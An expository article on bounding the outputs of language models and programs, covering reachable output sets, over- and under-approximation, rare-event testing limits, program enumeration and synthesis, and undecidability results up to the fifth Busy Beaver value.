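# Bounding the space of programs a learned AI system can produce

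## What does it mean to bound what an AI system can produce?

A bound on what an AI system can produce is a claim either that a set contains every result the system could give, or that the system could give every result in the set. Computer scientists have long worked out such bounds for ordinary programs, whose instructions someone wrote. Developers fit a learned system to data instead of writing its instructions, and much of what they know about its limits comes from trying it out.

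Testing an AI system leaves gaps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Ruling something out requires a bound on the right thing. "What the system can produce" may refer to the functions that its design could compute, the behaviour of the one network that came out of training, the texts that this network can emit, or, when those texts are computer programs, what the programs do when someone runs them. These four sets are different and easy to confuse.

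### The parts of a language model

A neural network consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, and weights, which are the many adjustable numbers used in those steps. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the training data better. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts weights as part of a model because they change while developers build the model and usually stay fixed after its release. It excludes a user's prompt, which doesn't meet those criteria.

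A language model is a network that works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary, often pieces of words. In each forward pass, it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. This process, called autoregressive generation, continues until the software picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

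The rule for picking each token affects almost everything below. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. This is the only step that involves chance. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that turns a prompt and the tokens emitted so far into a probability distribution, and treats only the finished response as random. A prompt changes the context and the intermediate numbers that the network computes from it, but it doesn't change the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

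### One coding assistant, four sets

Suppose a coding assistant consists of a language model and software that passes a programmer's request to the model as a prompt and gives back the output as a Python program. The programmer asks for a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers.

Before training, the weights could take any values, and each choice gives a different function from input text to next-token probabilities. The set of all these functions is the architecture's range, and researchers call its extent expressivity. A proof that no choice of weights lets the architecture carry out a certain computation in one forward pass holds for every assistant built on that architecture. But the range also contains functions that no training run would find, so the fact that a function is in the range is weak evidence about any actual product.

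Training picks out a single function from that range. This function is the trained network's behaviour, and one can imagine it as an enormous table listing the output probabilities for every possible input. Someone who knows only the architecture knows only that the table is one of those in the range. For a large model, the range includes functions that write excellent code and functions that generate random characters.

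The texts that the assistant can emit depend on the table, the prompt, the decoding rule, the length limit and any filters the developers have added. For a single prompt, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) represents the possible continuations as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token and each path that reaches the end marker is a complete output. Greedy decoding follows one path through this tree, while sampling can follow any path to which the model gives nonzero probability.

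If the prompt may vary too, the set of possible outputs grows, and it matters who may vary the prompt and how. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) holds one piece of text fixed and defines the reachable output set as the outputs that some additional input can bring about. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) calls a sequence accessible if at least one prompt leads to it under greedy decoding, even if that prompt is a string of numbers that corresponds to no text. These definitions can give different answers for the same model. A claim that the assistant "cannot emit" some program is therefore incomplete unless the permitted prompts are specified, since a limit that holds for ordinary requests may fail for an attacker who can type anything.

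Finally, what the emitted programs do when a computer runs them depends on the data they receive and on the files and networks they can access.

Now suppose the developers add a filter, so that the assistant returns an output only if it parses, meaning that it obeys Python's grammar. (Later sections cover ways to impose such a rule during generation.) If the filter has no bugs, it guarantees that every returned output is syntactically valid Python, but it rules out little else that the programmer might worry about. The correct function body `return a if a > b else b` passes the filter, but so does `return a`, which is wrong whenever `b` is larger. A function that loops forever also passes, as does one that deletes the user's files before returning the right answer.

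### Program text and program behaviour

The grammar is only the shallowest check that a program can pass. Many languages also have static rules, which a compiler checks without running the program. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a request for a Rust function that strips a header from a message and formats the result for logging. A language model might answer with code that the compiler rejects because one variable borrows its contents from the message instead of holding its own copy.

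Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so judging it requires a standard of correctness. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Spiess, 2025) uses the usual one, that code is correct if it meets a given specification of the problem. In practice, people check this by running tests. The paper mentions a case in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, proposed a fix for a crash in Microsoft's .NET software. The fix added a superficial check on array bounds and left the faulty algorithm unchanged. A reviewer who looked only at the text might well have found it reasonable.

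Tests don't close the gap either. In one example from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a program passed all its functional tests but let an attacker insert extra header lines into a web server's response. Across four openly available models given plain prompts, 29.2% of the samples that worked as intended failed the security tests. When the prompt included security guidance, a model blocked the header attack, but most of its attempts also rejected legitimate requests that listed more than one preferred language. So a program can satisfy a bound on one aspect of its behaviour (no injected headers) and still fail on another (serving every valid request).

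A semantic property is a property of what a program does when run, rather than how its text looks. Programs with different text can behave the same way. `return max(a, b)` does the same job as the conditional expression above, and a programmer can add any number of comments to either one without changing its behaviour. Counting the programs an assistant can emit therefore doesn't tell us how many different things they can do. Determining a program's behaviour from its text is also hard in principle, because no algorithm can answer every semantic question about arbitrary programs.

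### Bounds from above and from below

Nobody can specify most of these sets exactly, so people work with either an over-approximation, which contains every possible result and perhaps some impossible ones, or an under-approximation, which contains only possible results and perhaps misses some.

*Program analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Bruni and Gori (2024), illustrates the difference with a small program. The variable y starts at 0, x may be any whole number, and the program's only instruction sets y to 42 if x is even. At the end, either x is even and y is 42, or x is odd and y is still 0.

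- "y is 0 or 42" is an over-approximation. It covers every real outcome, but it also admits x = 1 with y = 42, which can't happen.
- "x is even and y is 42" is an under-approximation. Everything it describes can happen, and it leaves out all the odd cases.
- "y is 42" is neither. It admits the impossible x = 1, y = 42 and leaves out the perfectly possible x = 1, y = 0.

Tony Hoare's 1969 logic proves over-approximating statements about programs, while Peter O'Hearn's 2020 incorrectness logic, the subject of the slides, proves under-approximating ones.

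Whether we need an over-approximation or an under-approximation depends on the claim. Let R be the true set of results, O an over-approximation of R, U an under-approximation of R, and B the set of results that someone fears. A safety claim is that the system never produces a result in B. If O and B share no members, the claim follows, because O contains R. A capability claim is that the system can produce a result in B. One confirmed example in both U and B proves this, because U lies inside R.

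If O and B overlap, the overlap may contain only impossible results, in which case the alarm is false. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) treats such false alarms as an inevitable consequence of over-approximation. For the same reason, as *LOUD* (2024) points out, an over-approximation alone cannot establish that a particular behaviour can occur. If U and B do not overlap, we cannot conclude anything about whether the system can produce a result in B. This is the reasoning behind Edsger Dijkstra's 1976 remark that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

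Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The set of all possible texts over-approximates the output of every language model, and the empty set under-approximates it, but neither bound is useful. It is difficult to make O small or U large while keeping it sound.

Tests of AI systems build up U. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, since other people may later draw more out of the model than the developer did. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that failure on a test does not imply that the underlying competence is missing. This matters most for claims that a model lacks some dangerous skill. Such a claim is worded as a claim about capability but is logically a "never" claim, which failed attempts cannot prove. Bhargava and colleagues use both lower and upper bounds. Each prompt they find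 by search adds an output to the lower bound on the reachable set, and their mathematical analysis puts an upper limit on what one component of the network can do.

A single example proves that the assistant can write a working sorting routine, but not that it will do so on most requests.

### Impossible, improbable and not yet seen

A result is impossible if it lies outside the set of results the system can produce, whatever the permitted prompt and whatever random choices are made during generation. It is improbable if it is in the set but rarely comes up. A result that has not yet appeared in testing could be either impossible or improbable.

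Suppose the coding assistant emits a file-deleting program once in a million requests, on average. A developer who tries 1,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of catching it. The assistant can be expected to emit about a thousand such programs in a billion requests from the public. This difference in scale is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

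A clean test record limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n for large n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect. The result puts an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how often the harm occurs, but does not show that the treatment is harmless. For the assistant, 1,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.3%, which is compatible with three million bad programs in a billion requests. Clean tests can't distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that a count of zero looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

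All of this makes the large assumption that the public's requests resemble the test requests. How improbable a behaviour is depends on the distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it brings out the behaviour, and the risk is often concentrated in the few queries where that chance is highest. An average of one in a million might come from one request in 500,000 that triggers the deletion half the time. An attacker who knows that request has a one in two chance of triggering the deletion each time they send it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make the same point about deliberate attacks, and add that use on a large enough scale can make low-probability events eventually certain.

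Some definitions of what a system can produce exclude unlikely outputs. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines one version of the reachable set to include only sentences above a chosen probability threshold, partly because random strings of tokens are so unlikely. This seems sensible for describing typical output. A sentence below the threshold is still possible, though, so a safety claim based on this set means only that unsafe sentences are improbable.

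### Enumerable and decidable

In the theory of computation, a set is enumerable if a computer can list its members so that each appears after finitely many steps, even if the list never ends. A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time.

The set of all valid Python programs is enumerable. A computer can go through every string in order of length, alphabetically within each length, and keep the ones that parse. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method. The bytes of a program also represent a number, so counting upwards passes through every program. Whether a given string parses is also decidable, because the parser always finishes with an answer.

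The two notions differ for programs that eventually stop. A computer can list these programs by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each program that finishes. Every program that stops will eventually appear on the list. A program that hasn't appeared may be slow or may run forever, and however long we wait, its absence doesn't prove that it will never appear. This is true even though the procedure involves no randomness.

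The trouble disappears in principle for finite sets, because a computer can check each member in turn and then stop. The coding assistant's possible outputs form such a set. As Melo and colleagues note, developers force a language model's generation loop to halt after a fixed number of steps, even if the end marker hasn't appeared, and a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of limited length.

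## How are finite program spaces counted and listed?

Checking every member of a finite set is practical only if the set is small enough, so it helps to count the programs first. The count starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building programs out of smaller pieces.

In a small example language, programs are arithmetic expressions with one whole-number input, x. Under its four grammar rules, an expression is x, 1, two expressions joined by +, or two expressions joined by ×, with brackets around each joined pair. The program space (the set of all programs the language allows) is infinite, but only finitely many expressions have a given number of operators.

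An expression with k operators is a tree. Each operator joins two smaller expressions, and each of the k + 1 leaves is x or 1. The number of possible tree shapes is the Catalan number C(k) = (2k)! / (k! (k+1)!), which is 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 for k = 0 to 4. With two operators, for example, there are two shapes, because the brackets can go around the first two leaves or the last two. Each operator can be + or ×, so there are 2ᵏ ways to choose the operators, and there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ ways to choose the leaves. So there are C(k) · 2ᵏ · 2ᵏ⁺¹ expressions with k operators.

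A recursive count gives the same number and also works for grammars that have no simple formula. Let N(k) be the number of expressions with k operators. One operator sits at the top of the tree, and the other k − 1 are split between its two sides. Each split contributes the product of the counts for the two sides, and the sum of these products is doubled for the choice of + or ×. Since N(0) = 2 and N(1) = 8, N(2) = 2 × (2·8 + 8·2) = 64, and larger values of k are computed the same way.

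### Many expressions, few functions

The eight expressions with one operator are x+x, x+1, 1+x, 1+1, x×x, x×1, 1×x and 1×1. They compute only six different functions: 2x, x+1, 2, x², x and 1. This overlap grows as expressions get larger.

| Operators | Expressions | Different functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 64 | 14 |
| 3 | 640 | 33 |
| 4 | 7,168 | 84 |

Each row's functions include all those from the row above, because multiplying by 1 adds an operator without changing the function. At four operators, an average of 85 expressions compute each function. Someone looking for a program that does a particular job would like to try each function only once.

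### Bottom-up enumeration

Most successful solvers for problems of this kind use bottom-up enumeration, building larger programs from smaller ones they have already built, according to *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Meyer and Tepe, 2025). For the expression language, this works as follows.

1. Put x and 1 in a bank.
2. Form all expressions of the next size by joining pairs from the bank.
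3. Run each new expression on a fixed list of test inputs. If something in the bank already gives the same outputs, throw the new expression away.
4. Add the survivors to the bank and go back to step 2.

Step 3, pruning by observational equivalence, saves a lot of work even here. Suppose the only test input is x = 10. Every function in the table is a polynomial with single-digit coefficients, so the digits of the output are the coefficients (x² + 3x + 2 gives 132) and no two functions give the same output. Four of the eight one-operator expressions survive. Joining those four with x or 1, in either order and with either operator, gives 32 candidates at the next size instead of 64. By the end of the fourth size, the solver has tested 418 expressions instead of 7,882 and kept 84 in the bank, one for each function.

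The pruning doesn't make the solver miss a solution, provided that a solution is any program that gives the right outputs on the test inputs. A larger expression uses only the outputs of its parts, so replacing a part with the expression in the bank that has the same outputs on those inputs doesn't change the larger expression's outputs on them.

Meyer and Tepe note the risk that programs which agree on some inputs may differ on others. For example, 3x and x² + 2 both give 3 and 6 on the test inputs 1 and 2, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 11. Since 3x needs fewer operators, it enters the bank first and the solver discards x² + 2. A user who wanted x² + 2 gets the wrong program and has to wait for a new search after adding the example 3 → 11. The bank therefore covers every behaviour that programs up to the chosen size show on the test inputs, but not every function those programs compute.

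### Syntax-guided synthesis

Syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) uses a logical formula to describe the wanted program for all inputs at once. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as finding a program that satisfies both a formula and a grammar. The grammar fixes the set of candidates. In the standard file format, a problem consists of a background theory (such as whole-number arithmetic), the function to find, an optional grammar for that function, and the constraints the function must satisfy.

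One could use the expression grammar to ask for a function f such that f(x) > x² for every whole number x, such as x² + 1. No list of tests can establish that a candidate meets this condition, so the solver also needs a prover. If a candidate fails, the prover can often supply an input that shows the failure, and the solver adds that input to the tests.

SyGuS gave researchers a common set of problems. Five solvers competed on more than 1,600 of them in 2018, and the last competition was in 2019. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested cvc5, a conventional solver, and two language models on 148 SyGuS problems. cvc5 found 137 correct programs. GPT-5 found 143 with one attempt at each problem, while a much smaller Qwen model found 96 with repeated attempts. cvc5's answers obey the grammar by construction, but a language model can write anything, so the researchers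 had to check the language models' answers against the grammar as well as the formula.

### Storing a huge set as shared parts

A solver can keep every program in a program space that fits the examples seen so far, instead of looking for just one. These programs form a version space, which *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines for hypotheses in general. Listing a version space is often infeasible, but many of its programs share parts, and a version space algebra takes advantage of this.

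*Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes three kinds of node in this data structure. A leaf lists programs explicitly, a union node combines the sets below it, and a join node applies one operator to every combination of programs from the sets below it. Suppose a program must return 6 when x = 2. One leaf could list three one-operator expressions that give 2 (1+1, x×1 and 1×x), and another could list two that give 3 (x+1 and 1+x). Joining the leaves with × represents six correct programs, and joining them in the opposite order represents six more. A union node over the two joins represents all twelve, although the structure lists only five small expressions. The savings grow with depth. If a program has ten independent parts with a thousand alternatives each, the structure can represent all 10³⁰ possible programs by storing 10,000 alternatives.

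FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that fills in a column from a few examples, brought the method to ordinary users. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the algorithm. Suppose a user types 425-706-7709 next to a cell that contains (425)-706-7709. The output has 12 characters, so the algorithm draws 13 nodes, one for each position before, between and after them. It then draws an edge from each position to every later one, for a total of 78. It labels each edge with all the ways to produce the stretch of output between those two positions. The stretch "706", for example, could be a fixed string, the second number in the input, or the text between the input's first and last hyphens.

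Every path from the first node to the last is then a way to assemble the output. There are 2,048 paths, and the number of programs each one represents is the product of the numbers of labels on its edges. The algorithm counts all the programs without listing them by moving through the nodes from left to right. For each edge entering a node, it multiplies the count at the node where the edge starts by the number of labels on the edge, then adds these products to get the new node's count.

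When the user gives a second example, the algorithm builds another graph and intersects the two, which leaves only the programs that fit both examples. If the examples need different treatment, it sorts them into groups and learns a condition to tell the groups apart. The process took less than 0.1 seconds on average across more than 100 problems.

Keeping the whole set also lets the software run all the remaining programs on every other row of the spreadsheet and highlight any row where they disagree. Where they all agree, the user doesn't need to know which program is the intended one, provided it is in the set. Gulwani proved that the graph for a single example contains every consistent program without conditionals, apart from some restrictions on loops. For programs with conditionals, he only conjectured that the algorithm finds a consistent program whenever one exists.

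In *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples*, Singh and Gulwani (2012) counted the expressions consistent with a user's examples in a language with added table lookups, which let a program turn a month's number into its name. Across 50 problems, there were typically between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ such expressions. The structures that held them had sizes of about 100 to 2,000, counting one unit per symbol.

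The software ranked the intended program first after at most three examples on every problem, but it did so because it ranked simpler programs higher, not because the examples had eliminated the others. *SynGuar* (2021) computes a sound upper bound on the number of programs still consistent with the examples. In the paper's main illustration, the bound is 10⁴² after one example, and guaranteeing that the chosen program is, with high probability, close to the right one takes far more examples, 149 in total.

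### E-graphs

A version space collects programs that fit some examples, while an e-graph collects programs that are provably equal. Theorem provers used e-graphs from the late 1970s, and *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) made them faster for optimising and synthesising programs. The user supplies rewrite rules that hold for all inputs, such as a × 1 = a and a + b = b + a. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) defines an e-graph as a set of classes of equivalent nodes, where each node is an operator whose arguments are classes instead of particular expressions.

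In the expression (x × 1) + 1, x, 1, the product and the sum each start in their own class. The rule a × 1 = a merges the product's class with that of x. The merged class, A, contains x and "A × 1". Because "A × 1" refers back to A, it forms a loop, and A represents infinitely many expressions: x, x × 1, (x × 1) × 1 and so on. The sum's class now contains "A + 1", which represents x + 1 with any of those expressions in place of x. The rule for swapping the sides of + adds "1 + A" to the sum's class. *babble* (2022) uses the same kind of loop for programs that draw shapes, where scaling a figure by 1 never changes it.

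Equality saturation applies all the rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new. Some rules make the graph grow forever, as *rEGGression* (2025) notes, so in practice the software stops at a time limit.

Observational equivalence can merge two expressions that differ on some input, but an e-graph with correct rules never does. The e-graph may still keep equal expressions apart, because proving them equal needs a missing rule or more time. Counting its classes can therefore overstate the number of different functions, while counting the expressions that remain after merging by observational equivalence can understate it. E-graphs are otherwise similar to version space algebras. Koppel (2021) shows in *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata* that tree automata, which are finite systems of rules for recognising sets of trees, generalise both.

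### What learning adds

A solver still needs an order in which to try programs. A learned prior gives a probability to each grammar rule at each open position in a half-built program. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules used to build a program gives the probability of that program, and the solver can try programs from most to least probable. Since the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, at most 1/p programs can have probability p or more. If the prior gives the right program a probability of one in a million, the solver will reach it within the first million programs.

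The prior changes only the order of the search if every program has a nonzero probability and the solver never discards a candidate. Practical systems don't always meet these conditions. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) prompts a language model for a handful of draft programs, then favours the grammar rules that the drafts use in similar contexts. On a collection of visual puzzles, the search solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 13% for the drafts alone. A minimum score keeps every rule available, so misleading drafts only delay the solution. But one of the two search methods it tests keeps only a fixed number of high-scoring candidates, and can discard a part that the solution needs.

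Other methods remove programs on purpose. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, Egolf and Tripakis (2026) use a language model to order the search and separate logical checks to narrow the set. Suppose the task is to insert an item into a list, and a half-written program already returns an empty list whenever the input list is empty. Every completion will omit the item in that case, so the solver discards them all at once without losing a correct program. The combined method solved 30 of 32 problems, compared with 22 for the best version without a language model and none for the language model alone. By contrast, Meyer and Tepe accept that their solver may miss a solution in return for speed. It ignores programs whose outputs are too far from the desired ones by a chosen measure of distance.

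A learned library instead makes some programs shorter. Suppose we add a function sq(a) = a × a to the expression language. Writing x⁸ in the original language takes seven multiplications, because an expression can't reuse an intermediate result. With the new function, it takes three operations, as sq(sq(sq(x))). There are now slightly more expressions of each size, but listing every expression up to the size needed for x⁸ means going through 1,112 expressions (up to three operations) instead of more than 15 million (up to seven).

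DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns both a library and a prior. It first searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks. Then it adds fragments that the solutions share to its library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network, partly on random programs drawn from the library, to predict which functions will be useful for a task. It then repeats the cycle.

The fragments that solutions have in common may be visible only after the solutions are rewritten. In one case, the researchers stored about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in a structure of a million nodes that combines ideas from version space algebras and e-graphs.

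After six cycles, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a list-sorting program with five function calls. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. They explain the gain with a rough rule that search effort grows like breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. DreamCoder's library reduces depth but adds a little breadth, and its network reduces breadth.

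Adding sq or a sorting routine changes which functions fit within a size limit, but not which functions the language can express, since anyone can expand the new name into its definition. For example, "no program of at most three operations computes x⁸" is true of the original expression language but false once sq is added, so a bound based on program length applies only to a particular set of basic operations.

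### Why length defeats exhaustive listing

For long expressions, each extra operator multiplies the number of expressions by almost 16. A computer that lists a billion per second would take 35 seconds to list all the expressions with ten operators, about 240 days for those with fifteen, and more than 450,000 years for those with twenty.

Removing duplicates slows this growth but doesn't stop it. For example, an expression can be built from x in k steps, each of which uses one operator to either multiply the result by x or add 1. Different sequences of steps give different functions, because we can work out the steps from the final polynomial. If it has a constant term, the last step was adding 1, and otherwise it was multiplying by x. We can then undo that step and repeat. So expressions with k operators compute at least 2ᵏ different functions. With 100 operators that is more than 10³⁰, too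 many to list even after removing every duplicate.

Programs in everyday programming languages are much longer and have more choices at each point. If a coding assistant's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly one or two lines of code. Counting only valid Python programs barely reduces this number, because putting a # in front of any line of text turns it into a comment, and a comment alone is a valid program.

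## What can be known about an infinite space of programs?

If programs can be any length, a list of all valid programs from shortest to longest never ends, but every program has a definite place on it. The programs can therefore be numbered in order, starting from 0. A computer can turn any number into the text of its program, and any program back into its number.

The set of functions that give 0 or 1 for each whole number is uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. Suppose some list f₀, f₁, f₂, … did, and let g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). Then g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list. Since programs can be listed, some functions have no program, and in fact nearly all of them have none. If we chose a function by tossing a coin for each whole number, the chance that it matched any particular program on every number would be zero, and adding up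 these zeros over the whole list of programs still gives zero.

### The halting problem

Now let fₙ be the function that program number n computes. Since g is not on the list, no program computes it. A program that runs program n on the input n and returns the opposite answer can fail to compute g, because program n may run forever on that input. Avoiding this would require a way to tell in advance which programs stop.

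Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose that `halts(p, x)` always finishes and correctly reports whether program p stops on input x. Then we could write this program:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` reports that it will run forever. The report is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist. For any proposed version of `halts`, the same argument gives a specific case in which that version returns a wrong answer or none.

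A computer can list every program that halts. It does this by running more and more programs for more and more steps, a method known as dovetailing. It can't also list every program that runs forever, because we could then run the two listings side by side and wait for a given program to appear on one of them. Every program belongs on exactly one list, so the wait would always end and we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

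No computer can list all the programs that run forever without also including some that halt, and this limits what can be proved. A computer can list every proof in a formal system, since proofs are finite strings and checking one is mechanical. If a system proved only true statements and could prove that each program that runs forever does so, a computer could use its proofs to list exactly those programs. So for any system that proves only true statements, there are programs that run forever but that the system cannot prove run forever. This is one form of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

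### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one lacks it, so the theorem covers nearly every question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem for sets of partial functions, which may have no value for some inputs because the program never returns one.

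The proof shows that a checker for this property could also be used to decide halting. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it returns the larger of two numbers. To find out whether some program p halts on an input x, we write a new program q that runs p on x, throws away the result, and then returns `max(a, b)`. If p halts on x, q always returns the larger number; otherwise, q never returns. So by running the checker on q, we could determine whether p halts on x for every p and x, which no algorithm can do.

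The same argument works for any property that some program has and an endless loop lacks, with that program in place of `max`. If an endless loop has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since swapping the answers of a decider for one gives a decider for the other.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and correctly decides, for every program, whether that program has the property. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text or of a limited run. For example, counting lines settles whether a program has at most 100 of them, and running it for 1,000 steps on the input 7 settles whether it stops within that limit.

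A procedure can also get around the theorem by giving fewer answers. Dovetailing over all inputs will confirm that a program returns something for at least one input if it does, but will run forever if it doesn't. Another procedure may answer "unknown" for programs it can't handle, or cover only a restricted language. In the language of expressions built from x, 1, + and ×, every program halts, and we can decide whether two expressions compute the same function by expanding both into polynomials and comparing the results.

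### Searching without knowing which programs halt

Undecidability doesn't stop a computer from finding a program that does a given job, provided that it can check the results. For example, it can check a proposed factor of a large number with one division. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. In round k, it runs each program of up to k bits for 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps, where n is the program's length in bits, and checks whatever the program prints. A program that would loop forever is stopped when its steps for the round run out, so it doesn't block the search.

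We assume that no program is the beginning of a longer one, which is true if every program ends with an end marker. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting a given program of ℓ bits would be 1/2ˡ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. If some program of ℓ bits finds a factor in t steps, the search finds one in fewer than 4 · 2ˡ · t steps, not counting the steps spent checking answers and switching between programs.

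The multiplier 4 · 2ˡ doesn't depend on N. Levin search is therefore as fast as the best factoring program, up to a constant multiple, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. But if the best program is 1,000 bits (125 characters) long, the constant is more than 10³⁰¹. The search in this form is impractical for all but very short programs, which is why the learned priors of program synthesis matter.

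### How many strings have short programs?

Levin search works best when a short program exists, and counting shows that few strings have one. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 binary programs shorter than n bits. A program that takes no input prints at most one string, so for every n, at least one n-bit string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Switching to another programming language changes which strings are compressible, but it can't raise this limit.

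The same counting argument applies to functions. A yes-or-no function of ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, and each program computes at most one of them. More than 99.9% of these functions need a program of at least 1,014 bits, almost as long as the 1,024-bit table of all the answers.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Dovetailing gives upper bounds on it, because the complexity is at most the length of any program found to print the string. To confirm that no shorter program prints it, we would have to know whether any of the shorter programs still running will eventually do so. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is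 a contradiction, because the complexity of that string would then be at most a few thousand bits.

Gregory Chaitin applied the same trick to proofs. His program searches for a proof that some string's complexity exceeds a million bits, then prints that string. It follows that any sound formal system has a complexity limit that it can't prove any particular string exceeds, although counting shows that nearly all long strings do.

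### The Busy Beaver problem

For a finite set of programs, a table of the right answers exists, and a program that looks them up is a decider. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule this out, but someone still has to find the answers. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó posed a problem that shows how much work finding them can take.

The problem concerns Turing machines, the simple model of a computer from Turing's 1936 proof. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states and an endless tape of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol in the current cell select an entry in a table. The entry either halts the machine or specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting if it starts on a tape of 0s.

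With five states, the table has ten entries. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations of symbol, direction and next state, so there are 21¹⁰ machines, about 16.7 trillion. Anyone who knows S(5) can decide whether a given machine halts by running it for S(5) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no algorithm can therefore compute S(n) for every n.

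In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which established a lower bound on S(5). Proving that this was the exact value required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) = 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do this. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic affiliation, finished the proof in 2024 and checked it with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

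The proof fills in a machine's table only when its run reaches a missing entry, so machines that differ only in entries they never use count as one. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Each one then goes through a series of deciders, algorithms that each recognise certain kinds of behaviour. Most deciders over-approximate the configurations a machine can reach. They search for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that no step of the machine can leave. Such a set proves that the machine runs forever, even if the set includes many configurations the machine never reaches.

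None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so members of the collaboration wrote a separate proof for each. One of these machines starts to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude in July 2026 to translate the S(5) proof into Lean, another proof checker, except for two of the hardest machines. Proofs for those two were complete by 25 July.

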